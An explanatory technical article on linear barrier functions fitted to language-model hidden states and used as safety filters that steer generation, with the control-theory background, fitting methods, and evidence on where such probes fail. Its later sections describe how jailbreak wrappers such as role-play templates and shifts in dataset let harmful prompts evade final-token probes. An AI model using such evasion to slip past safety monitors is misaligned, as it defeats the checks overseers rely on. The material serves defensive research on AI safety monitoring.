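# Linear Barriers as Safety Filters on the Hidden States of Language Models

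## Hidden states, safety filters and barrier functions

A linear barrier is a flat boundary that divides the internal vectors of a language model into a safe side and an unsafe side. Engineers usually fit it with a support vector machine (SVM), which picks the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes of examples, or with a similar classifier. A safety filter based on the barrier checks the model's internal vector during text generation. If the vector is on the unsafe side, the filter moves it back to the safe side before the model produces the next word, without changing the model's weights. The method applies an idea from control engineering, the field that develops ways to stabilize aircraft and keep robots from hitting obstacles, to vectors studied in research on the internals of transformers.

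### From tokens to hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Almost all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (the embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from other positions in the text (only earlier ones in a text-generating model), and the feedforward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

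The hidden state h is the vector that a transformer layer outputs for one token position. In Llama2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with about seven billion weights, h contains 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or roughly 13 million numbers.

Layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Both parts of a layer have a skip connection, as Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, describe the design: each part computes an update and adds it to what came in. Leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way,

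h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feedforward update.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token position has its own. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one token position and one depth. The additive design is convenient for filters because a filter can add a vector to the stream partway up the stack, just as the layers do, and all the layers above receive the changed sum.

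A language model generates text one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) describes this process as a loop. A predictor computes the probabilities from the text so far, a selector picks one token, and the text with that token added goes back into the predictor. The selector may draw a token at random according to the probabilities, or it may always take the most likely one, so that the same prompt always yields the same reply. The loop stops when the selector picks a special end-of-text token.

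Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barrier Steering* that, through attention, the hidden state at the newest position holds information about the prompt and the whole reply so far, not only the latest token. This is why a filter may be able to judge a half-written answer from a single vector.

### The safety filter

Control engineers describe a machine by its state (where it is and how fast it is moving) and by the action that a controller applies to it. The safe region is the set of states the machine is allowed to be in. A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine. It leaves the controller's default action unchanged if the machine will stay in the safe region, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe action. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, expresses "nearest" as a least-squares problem in which the filter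 chooses, among all actions u that satisfy the safety constraint, the one with the smallest ‖u − u_default‖².

Suppose a car is rolling toward a wall and must stay at least two metres away from it. The state is the distance d to the wall, the default action is the speed the driver asks for, and the safe region is every d of two metres or more. For simplicity, assume the filter acts once a second and the car changes speed instantly. At ten metres, the driver asks for five metres per second. This would leave the car five metres from the wall, so the filter does nothing. A second later, the driver asks for five again, which would put the car into the wall, so the filter cuts the speed to three metres per second, the smallest change that keeps the car in the safe region. Once the car is two metres from the wall, the filter holds it still if the driver asks to go forward and leaves any request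 to reverse unchanged.

Real cars cannot change speed instantly, so a filter that acts only at the two-metre line acts too late. Engineers therefore also limit how fast the car may approach the line from farther away. This limit is the barrier condition.

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) built a filter of this kind for a simulated four-wheeled vehicle that had to stay outside a fixed circle around an obstacle. The filter worked with any controller. It passed safe commands through unaltered and replaced unsafe ones with a safe command that it computed separately, and collisions fell by 99.4 to 100 percent. How engineers define the safe region determines which corrections a filter can make. In this case, the measure of safety used the car's distance and heading but ignored its speed, so the filter could intervene only by steering.

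Miyaoka and Inoue apply this picture to language, with the model as the vehicle and the text as its path. For a filter on hidden states, the state is h, the default action is to keep the h that the model has just computed, and the override is a correction, a vector that the filter adds to h. Editing hidden states while a model runs is called steering. Some steering methods add a vector of the same size at every token, whether or not anything is wrong. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) reserve "control" for methods that guarantee that the edited state meets a stated bound, and their own method intervenes only when the state is out of bounds.

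The analogy between robots and language models is weakest in how the unsafe region is located. A robot can measure where a wall is. In *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot with a laser scanner, labeled the points where the beams struck an obstacle as unsafe and points a set distance back toward the robot as safe, and trained an SVM to separate them. Nobody has an instrument that finds where harmful text begins in a 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states. For a language model, the safe region is the set of hidden states that a trained classifier accepts. The classifier can be wrong, so a guarantee that the hidden states stay in this set does not guarantee that the text is harmless.

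### Barrier functions and forward invariance

A barrier function b assigns a number to every state h. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside it, so the safe region is the set of all h with b(h) ≥ 0. For the car, b(d) = d − 2.

A linear barrier has the form

b(h) = w·h + c,

where w is a vector of the same length as h, c is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector w sets the direction in which safety increases, and c shifts the boundary along that direction. With only two numbers per state, w = (2, −1) and c = 1, the state (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 and is safe, while (0, 3) scores 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and is not. The boundary here is a straight line. In 4,096 dimensions it is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, and the safe region is a half-space, which is everything on one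 side of it. For Llama2-7B the whole barrier takes 4,097 numbers to store, and checking a state takes 4,096 multiplications, which is next to nothing beside the billions that the model performs for each token.

Interpretability researchers were already training small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to detect properties such as harmfulness. A linear barrier is a linear probe that is also used to intervene in generation. Tran and colleagues call the same learned function a classifier when it sorts states, a constraint when it restricts generation and a barrier function when it appears in the barrier condition.

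Positive means safe throughout what follows, but readers who go to the original papers will meet other conventions:

- Ames and colleagues also count positive as safe, but like most control engineers they write x for the state and h for the barrier function. Here h is always the hidden state and b the barrier.
- An older tool called the barrier certificate, from the 2000s, has the opposite sign, with positive values in the unsafe set.
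- Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, accept a state when a weighted sum of its features stays below a threshold. Threshold minus sum gives a barrier in the present sense.
- Silvestre and colleagues start from a toxicity score, where higher is worse, and subtract it from the highest score they allow.

A safe region is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. This means that if b(h₀) ≥ 0, then b(hₜ) ≥ 0 at every later time t. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out when this holds for a smoothly moving system. If b has a nonzero slope everywhere on the boundary, the region is forward invariant exactly when b is not decreasing at any boundary point. The car, for example, must be standing still or backing away when it is two metres from the wall. The barrier condition extends this requirement to the interior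 of the region, where b may fall, but only at a limited rate.

The definition applies only when the first hidden state is on the safe side. If a prompt puts that state on the unsafe side, the filter needs some way to move it to the safe side before trying to keep it there.

### Two kinds of time

Forward invariance requires a notion of time, and in a transformer time can be counted in layers or in tokens. If each layer is a time step, the state is the vector at one position, which moves from layer 1 to layer 32 during a single pass through a 32-layer model. If each token is a time step, the state is the newest hidden state at one fixed layer, which is updated with every token of the reply. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), uses both descriptions, treating the growing token sequence as the state in one place and the activations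 across layers (hidden states) in another.

Published filters differ in whether they treat layers or tokens as time steps. Cheng and Amo Alonso use layers, and correct the state after selected layers on every forward pass. Silvestre and colleagues also use layers, but they model depth as continuous time, steer only the vector at the first position, and require the vector at the last position to stay safe. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps that model and requires a minimum distance from the boundary. Tran and colleagues use tokens, and treat the difference between two successive hidden states at one layer as a velocity. Chen and colleagues also use tokens, because they view each token as one decision in a sequence. Miyaoka and Inoue use tokens too, but their state is the text itself, and their filter removes candidate tokens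 without changing any hidden state. The notation also varies, with t denoting the layer in Cheng and Amo Alonso's paper and the token in Tran and colleagues' paper.

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and this computation is deterministic once the preceding text is fixed. Generation continues token by token until the reply ends, and each step usually samples the next token at random. A tiny change in h can change which token is sampled, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

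A safety guarantee across layers does not imply one across tokens, or vice versa. A proof that the state stays safe from layer 1 to layer 32 covers the production of one token. The next token begins a new pass with new starting vectors, and the proof's assumptions must hold for those too. A filter that keeps the state at layer 20 safe from token to token does not constrain what layers 21 to 32 do with that state.

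### From labelled text to corrected text

Whichever clock it uses, a filter with a learned linear barrier is a chain of six steps.

1. Human annotators or an automatic classifier label a collection of texts as safe or unsafe.
2. The developer runs the texts through the model and stores the hidden states from a chosen layer, each with the label of its text.
3. An SVM or a similar method fits w and c, so that b(h) comes out positive for most of the safe examples and negative for most of the unsafe ones.
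4. While the model generates a reply, the filter computes b(h) for each new hidden state.
5. If b(h) is negative, the filter adds a correction, ideally the smallest one that brings b(h) back to zero.
6. The remaining layers run on the corrected state, the model picks a token, and the process returns to step 4.

Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before anyone uses the model, and steps 4 to 6 happen at every token. Describing Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, Nosrati and colleagues compare this split to a sensor and a controller. Chen and colleagues pause the forward pass at the chosen layer and overwrite the state there before letting the pass finish, so the user never sees a token that came from the rejected state.

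The chain takes in text at step 1 and outputs text at step 6. The steps in between operate on vectors, and the filter never checks the resulting sentence. The reply can therefore be harmful even if the arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is exact, because the boundary from step 3 may be in the wrong place or the later layers may undo the correction.

### Dates

Srinivasan and colleagues posted their SVM-based barrier for robots, which had a curved boundary, in March 2020. Cheng and Amo Alonso followed in May 2024 with closed-form linear control of activations. That August, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) published the first version of their filter on text in *CBF-LLM*. Chen and colleagues introduced their safety polytope, a safe region with several flat sides, in May 2025. Silvestre and colleagues published a proof for an idealised transformer in December 2025. Tran and colleagues' learned curved barriers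 followed in February 2026, and Singh and colleagues' proof with a safety margin in October 2026.

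## Learning a linear boundary from labelled hidden states

To fit w and c, a developer needs hidden states hᵢ, each with a label yᵢ that is +1 for safe text and −1 for unsafe text.

The running example from here on is a barrier with only two numbers per state: w = (3, 4) and c = −10. The state (1, 1) scores b = 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so it lies on the unsafe side. The score is not yet a distance, because multiplying w and c by ten leaves the boundary where it was and turns −3 into −30. Dividing by the length of w removes the ambiguity. The signed distance from a state to the boundary is

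b(h) / ‖w‖,

and here ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The state (1, 1) therefore has a signed distance of −0.6, meaning that it is 0.6 units from the boundary on the unsafe side.

### The support vector machine

To find the boundary with the widest gap, an SVM first fixes the scale of w by requiring b(hᵢ) ≥ 1 on safe examples and b(hᵢ) ≤ −1 on unsafe ones, or yᵢb(hᵢ) ≥ 1 for both. The strip between b = −1 and b = 1 then contains no examples. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so a shorter w gives a wider strip. In the running example, the width is 0.4.

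Real data rarely leave the strip empty. A soft-margin SVM lets each example fall short of the requirement by an amount ξᵢ, called slack, and charges for it. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, state the objective, which in the present notation is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ ξᵢ
subject to yᵢ(w·hᵢ + c) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

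The least slack that meets the constraint is max(0, 1 − yᵢb(hᵢ)), known as the hinge loss. In the running example:

- The state (1, 1), labelled unsafe, has yb = 3 and costs nothing.
- The state (1.5, 1.5), labelled safe, has b = 0.5. It is on the correct side but inside the strip, and costs 0.5.
- The state (2, 2), labelled unsafe, has b = 4. It is on the wrong side and costs 5.

The number C sets how heavily training penalises slack. A high C gives fewer training errors but a narrower strip, and a single mislabelled text can then move the boundary a long way.

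The fitted w is a weighted sum of training states, w = Σ αᵢyᵢhᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C. The weight αᵢ is zero for every example that lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the strip. The examples with nonzero weight are called support vectors. Deleting any other example and retraining gives the same boundary. Borderline and mislabelled texts therefore determine the boundary, and adding more blatantly harmful examples may not move it.

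### Logistic regression and class means

Logistic regression also fits a w and a c, but it replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + exp(−yᵢb(hᵢ))) and treats 1/(1 + exp(−b)) as the probability that a state is safe. For the state (1, 1) that probability is about 5 percent. The loss never reaches zero, so every example affects the boundary, though distant ones affect it very little. Cheng and Amo Alonso use a loss of this kind, cross-entropy, and train against toxicity scores between 0 and 1, because they want the probe to estimate the degree of toxicity as well as classify states as safe or unsafe.

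A cruder method sets w to the average safe state minus the average unsafe state. The fixed-direction steering methods that Tran and colleagues use for comparison get their directions this way. This method needs no optimisation, but it gives only a direction, so the developer still has to choose c, for instance by placing the boundary midway between the two averages. The method also ignores how widely the states scatter around their averages.

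Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a statistical method from 1936, corrects for the scatter by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class scatter matrix. Suppose the means differ by (3, 1), the first entry has variance 1 within each class, the second has variance ¼, and the two are uncorrelated. LDA divides each entry of the difference by its variance and gets (3, 4), the direction of the running example. The second entry gains weight because it varies so little within each class that even a small difference in it is informative.

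*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) compares logistic regression and an SVM on the same hidden states. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts that raise an alarm, and which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model from Meta, the two methods differed by at most 0.012 on each of 14 English test sets. On BERT-base, an older model that reads text but does not generate it, the SVM led by up to 0.059. The choice of method therefore hardly matters for detection in text generators. It may matter more for a filter, because two equally accurate boundaries can have different w, and the filter also corrects hidden states along w.

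### Making the safe region more cautious

The standard objective penalizes both kinds of error equally. However, a filter that accepts an unsafe state may let harmful text through, whereas one that rejects a safe state only edits it needlessly. Srinivasan and colleagues, in their work on robots, therefore replace C with two penalties, a finite C⁺ for errors on safe examples and an infinite C⁻ for errors on unsafe ones. With a linear boundary, this can make the filter reject many safe states, because even one unsafe example deep among the safe ones must fall on the unsafe side. In the worst case, the optimal solution is w = 0 and c = −1, which rejects everything.

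Tran and colleagues put a separate, finite weight on unsafe errors. Such a weight is useful when the classes are imbalanced. Of the 2,752,512 hidden states they collected from Llama-2-7B, only 100,035 are labelled unsafe, so a classifier that accepted every state would be right 96 percent of the time.

A developer can also train with equal penalties and lower c afterwards. In the running example, going from c = −10 to c = −12 moves the boundary 2/5 = 0.4 units into the formerly safe side. The state (1, 2) drops from b = 1 to b = −1, so the filter now corrects it. Lowering c takes no retraining but only shifts the boundary, whereas training with unequal penalties can also tilt it.

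With a logistic probe, the threshold can be set as a probability. Cheng and Amo Alonso let the user choose the highest toxicity probability p that the filter will allow, which caps the probe's linear toxicity score at ln(p/(1 − p)). The cap is 0 for p = 0.5 and about −5.3 for p = 0.005, the limit that worked best in their comparisons with other methods. With such a strict limit, the filter also edits many states whose text was harmless.

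### Layer, token and label

Before any fitting starts, the developer must decide which hidden states to collect and who labels them. Three published filters made these choices differently.

| Filter | Layer | Training states | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One intermediate layer | Last token of each text | Human annotators, or whether an attack succeeded |
| Cheng and Amo Alonso | Every layer after the eighth, each with its own probe | Last token of each text | Automatic toxicity and sentiment classifiers |
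| Tran and colleagues | Layer 20 | Every token of each reply | Automatic classifier of harmful replies |

**Layer.** Ermellino and colleagues compute an LDA direction at each layer, score 100 held-out prompts with it, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe prompt scores as more unsafe than a randomly drawn safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. For implicit hate speech in Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC rose from 0.55 at the input to 0.83 at layer 13 and then stayed at 0.80 or above, so a developer can choose among many nearly equivalent layers. Cheng and Amo Alonso saw a similar levelling-off around layer 8, so they start their filter there.

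The layer where hidden states are easiest to classify may not be the best one to edit. Saglam and colleagues found that topics separate most cleanly near the last layer, but a correction there leaves almost no layers to turn the changed state into fluent text. Cheng and Amo Alonso cite earlier findings that steering works best at intermediate layers.

**Token position.** Attention in a text generator reaches only backward, so the last token's hidden state is the natural one to pair with a label for the whole text. This gives one clean training example per text. However, Chen and colleagues train on states at the end-of-text marker but check the state before every new token, so most of the states the filter checks come from unfinished sentences, which were absent from its training data.

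Tran and colleagues avoid the mismatch by copying each reply's label to all its tokens. A reply of 200 tokens yields 200 examples, and a few hundred harmful requests yield millions. But the label applies to the whole reply, and nobody has marked where the harm begins. If a reply opens with a polite sentence and a definition before it gives instructions for a weapon, the hidden states for the polite sentence are labelled unsafe too.

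Tran and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that each hidden state carries context, and a state early in the reply may reveal that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. But the label at that token is a forecast of how the reply will turn out. If the model samples its words at random, two replies to the same prompt can share their first ten tokens, and so have identical hidden states there, yet end up with opposite labels. No boundary, linear or not, can classify both correctly. Long replies also contribute more examples than short ones. And because states at neighbouring tokens are far from independent, two million states hold much less information than two million separate texts would.

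A probe trained on automatic labels learns to imitate the classifier that produced them. Cheng and Amo Alonso use the same classifiers to label the training texts and to grade the filtered model's output, and Tran and colleagues do the same with their classifier of harmful replies. Any systematic error in such a classifier passes into the boundary, and an evaluation that uses the same classifier cannot reveal it. Labels based on whether an attack succeeded record only what one model did under particular attacks, so they may be a poor guide to harms that those attacks were not designed to elicit.

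### Why training accuracy proves little

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost anything. The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how much in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. There are 2ᴺ ways to label them safe or unsafe, and the number of labellings that some flat boundary separates perfectly is

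2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A straight line fails only on the two labellings in which the classes sit crosswise. With six points the formula gives 32 out of 64, exactly half.

Dividing by 2ᴺ turns the count into a probability, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is one half when N = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 points for hidden states with 4,096 entries. If a developer stored the hidden states of 8,194 texts and labelled them "safe" or "unsafe" by coin toss, a flat boundary would have an even chance of separating the two groups without error. With up to 4,097 points, it would always succeed. The chance falls abruptly, from above 99.999 percent at 7,800 points to below 0.001 percent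 at 8,600.

Developers must therefore judge the boundary by its accuracy on held-out texts, which the fitting procedure never used. Even perfect accuracy on a few thousand training texts is no evidence that the model represents safety. When a reply's label is copied to each of its tokens, developers must hold out whole replies, because otherwise nearly identical states from neighbouring tokens end up in both the training and test sets. Tran and colleagues go further and hold out whole kinds of request, training on 320 harmful behaviours and testing on 80 others.

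### Evidence that a flat boundary fits

Saglam and colleagues tested linear separability in 11 open models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They took abstracts of scientific preprints on six topics (computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics), with 14,560 to 20,000 per topic, and stored the hidden state at the last input token of each. They then fitted an SVM to each of the 15 pairs of topics with C = 10¹⁰, a penalty large enough to rule out any avoidable error. They counted a pair as separable if the boundary misclassified none of the abstracts used to fit it.

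Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B separated all 15 pairs at their best layers. Four other models separated 14, and most failures involved computer science and electrical engineering, which overlap in subject matter. GPT-2 XL separated eight pairs. The two smallest GPT-2 models separated none, although even the smallest classified about 97 percent of abstracts correctly on average.

Each pair contains more than 31,000 abstracts, far beyond Cover's halfway mark of 10,242 for the largest model's 5,120 dimensions, so chance cannot explain the perfect separations. To guard against chance fits, Saglam and colleagues dropped economics and quantitative finance, which had fewer abstracts than some models have dimensions. When rare words were masked, accuracy for most pairs stayed high until the masking threshold reached 50 to 60 percent, so the boundary does not depend on a handful of technical terms.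 Still, a perfect fit to known abstracts does not measure the error rate on new ones, and the distinction between physics and biology is much clearer than the one between safe and unsafe.

On safety, the same study used more than 260,000 prompts and found that plainly harmful and plainly harmless ones formed well-separated clusters. Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as a story or a game, overlapped with harmless prompts written in the same style. A six-layer neural network reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out prompts of four kinds, but its boundary can curve, so this result does not show how well a linear boundary would do.

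Ermellino and colleagues tested linear boundaries on held-out prompts. For each task, they used 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts for training, another 100 to choose the layer, and the rest of the dataset for testing, and repeated this with four different splits. A linear boundary can separate 500 points in the 3,072 dimensions of Llama-3.2-3B however they are labelled, so only the test scores are informative. With logistic regression on that model, F1 was 0.99 for violations of financial policies, 0.93 for education, 0.80 to 0.83 for social media, 0.88 for prompts that try to override a model's instructions, and 0.75 for implicit hate speech. Increasing the hate speech training set from 500 to 10,000 examples raised F1 only from 0.756 to 0.766, so too little data was probably not the main obstacle in this model.

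Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for every policy domain and every language, so despite the "single direction" in their title, they showed only that one direction can suffice within a domain, not that one direction suffices for harm in general. In what they call a causal test, they shifted the hidden states of correctly flagged prompts against the unsafe direction and applied the same probe again. Nearly all the states flipped to safe, while shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Arithmetic alone predicts this, because a shift of length α along the probe's own direction changes its score by α‖w‖, and a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to w. The test involved no generated text, so it doesn't show whether the model itself uses the direction.

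Cheng and Amo Alonso report held-out accuracy for the boundaries used in a working filter, at each layer of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained on 24,000 texts per attribute, tested on 6,000, and averaged over five random seeds. In the middle layers, the probes reached about 90 percent accuracy for toxicity and about 80 percent for sentiment. They reached nearly 100 percent for telling English from Spanish, although that training set had only about 1,600 sentences. These figures support a flat boundary as a good first approximation, but the toxicity boundary still misclassifies about one text in ten on balanced test data similar to the training data.

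### The space between the samples

The curved barrier that Srinivasan and colleagues fitted to laser scans in 2020 came from a kernel SVM, which replaces the products between states with a measure of similarity. They used the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. In outline, the barrier is

b(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/σ²) + c,

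so each support vector raises or lowers the score in its own neighbourhood, and the zero line can curve around an obstacle. In ten simulated runs among five obstacles, a robot whose barrier came from a complete set of scans followed nearly the same path as one that knew the true barrier. The largest gap between the paths averaged 0.056 units in a workspace of 3.2 by 2 units.

Srinivasan and colleagues give errors on unsafe samples an infinite penalty, which guarantees that the barrier is negative at every point where the laser struck an obstacle. This guarantee covers only the sampled points, so the theorem that the robot stays safe also assumes that the learned unsafe region contains the entire true unsafe region. They justify this assumption by the density of the scan, since laser scanners are available with as little as 0.08 degrees between beams. At a distance of ten metres, such beams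 are 1.4 centimetres apart. A scan this dense would not miss a wall, but it could miss a thin wire, and the robot could then hit the wire even though the barrier classified every sample correctly.

Hidden states cannot be sampled that densely. Placing just one sample at each corner of a 4,096-dimensional cube would take 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ samples, a number with 1,234 digits. A developer also cannot assume that harmful states form solid objects with surfaces, like walls.

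If a flat boundary accepts two states, it also accepts every state on the straight line between them. In the running example, (4, 0) scores 2 and (0, 4) scores 6, so their midpoint (2, 2) scores 4. If the states around (2, 2) lead to harmful text, no choice of w and c can exclude them and still accept both (4, 0) and (0, 4).

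## Where a learned boundary misjudges new text

Before a filter corrects a hidden state, it must detect whether the state needs correcting, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a harmful text whose hidden state it accepts (b(h) ≥ 0), and a false alarm is a harmless text whose hidden state it flags (b(h) < 0). Lowering c raises both the detection rate, which is the share of harmful texts flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts flagged.

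### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector flags 95 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, would be real. To make half the alarms real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1 percent of harmless requests while still catching 95 percent of harmful ones.

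A filter that checks every token can raise false alarms on many harmless replies even if its false-alarm rate per token is low. If each state in a harmless 200-token reply had an independent 1 percent chance of rejection, 87 percent of such replies would trigger the filter at least once. The true figure would be lower because states at neighbouring tokens are similar.

### Labels that measure something other than harm

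Automatic labels can be badly wrong about harm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 40 replies that had been automatically graded as harmful on HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. Only 3 met their stricter standard, which required that someone could act on the content. The sample is small, but it suggests that a boundary can inherit large errors from its labels.

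Some developers label prompts by how the model responded, such as whether it refused. This is risky because a model can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Chat software surrounds each user message with fixed template tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while states at the template tokens just after it cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings do not always match closely. Without the template tokens after the instruction, Llama-3-8B refused only 59 percent of harmful instructions instead of 96 percent.

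A boundary fitted to a model's refusals reflects what the model already refuses. It is therefore likely to accept the harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, the ones for which a filter is most needed. Moving the probe a few token positions along can also change what it measures.

### Features that accompany harm

Even when the training labels are correct, a boundary can rely on features that merely correlate with harm in the training data, such as topic or phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained SVMs on the last token's hidden state in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined up to 500 prompts from one harmful collection with up to 500 from one harmless collection. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same two collections, but detection fell sharply on new collections. An SVM for Llama-3.1-8B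 caught 29 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42 percent of those in AdvBench, a similar benchmark. An SVM for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama caught 13 and 17 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested what the SVMs had learned by using GPT-4o to turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread". The Llama-3.1-8B classifier still flagged 79 percent of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased these harmless prompts to break the original pattern, the classifier flagged only 4 percent. It had evidently learned how people phrase requests in AdvBench. Vocabulary also mattered. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words ("How to kill a Python process"), false-alarm rates were 40 to 80 percent.

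The benchmarks encourage such shortcuts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench greatly overuse openly incriminating phrases, which people with bad intentions rarely write. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used counts of words and short phrases instead of hidden states separated such data from ordinary prompts with 84 to 100 percent accuracy.

A filter applied to replies could learn a similar shortcut. If most of the safe replies in its training data are refusals, the boundary may separate apologies from compliance. The filter may then classify a helpful answer to a harmless question as unsafe.

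The models may still represent harm, since three of them answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. A small neural network trained on the same states also failed on the rewritten prompts, so the flat boundary was not the main problem. The training data is the more likely cause, because two narrow collections differ in many ways besides harm.

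### Text unlike the training data

More varied training data helps, but only partly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained a logistic regression probe on 17 of them, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. With this broader training, the Llama probe detected 91 percent of AdvBench prompts without training on any, but only 43 percent of HarmBench prompts. Results also varied unpredictably between models. On one set of attacks against AI agents, detection was 99 percent with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

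The probe may misjudge new text because it has learned to identify datasets. Several of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a prompt's source determined its label in those datasets. A second linear classifier identified the source of a prompt from its hidden state 89 percent of the time. Deleting the 16 directions that most strongly identify datasets lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that carry information about safety. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

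Probes sometimes transfer better than this. In *BASIS* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B learned to detect one of six types of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads. They then worked on the other five types with only a modest loss of calibration. But this experiment varied the type of attack rather than the dataset, and Fomin's probes did worse when the dataset changed.

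A boundary can also have the right direction but the wrong position. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on each of four models and set its threshold to give 5 percent false alarms on a curated set of ordinary instructions. On prompts that real users had typed into chatbots, the same thresholds gave 12 to 26 percent false alarms, so c was too low for real traffic.

Resetting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false alarms but made the probes miss many more harmful prompts. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1 percent, the probes caught an average of only 19 to 42 percent of prompts across 12 families of jailbreak, although their average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.95. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many with too many false alarms to be usable, so it can be high even when detection at a realistic threshold is poor. At the detection rates that Tehabsim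 and colleagues measured, only 2 to 4 percent of alarms would be real in the example where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

### Evidence before the last token

Many probes read only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, on the assumption that attention has gathered everything relevant there. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this assumption on three models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. Doda then presented new harmful requests, each both plainly and wrapped in jailbreak templates such as role-play. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of prompts that the final-token probe flagged. The last two show results for a second detector, described below, which reads the whole sequence of hidden states.

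| Model | Plain harmful | Wrapped harmful | Harmless (XSTest) | Wrapped harmful, sequence | Harmless (XSTest), sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

A different threshold would not solve the problem, because catching more wrapped requests would mean flagging even more harmless ones. The probe first reduces each state to 64 numbers, which discards nearly all of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts. Only 2.4 to 3.5 percent of that difference (by squared length) lies within the 64 directions it keeps, compared with about 1.6 percent for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Keeping 1,024 numbers instead raised detection of wrapped requests slightly for Llama and Mistral and lowered it for OLMo3. A linear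 barrier reduces the state to a single number, so differences at right angles to w do not affect its output.

Doda next ran the same probe at earlier positions. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the wrapper contained the original request word for word. The probe fired somewhere within the request in all 279, but its score had fallen below the threshold by the end of the prompt. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

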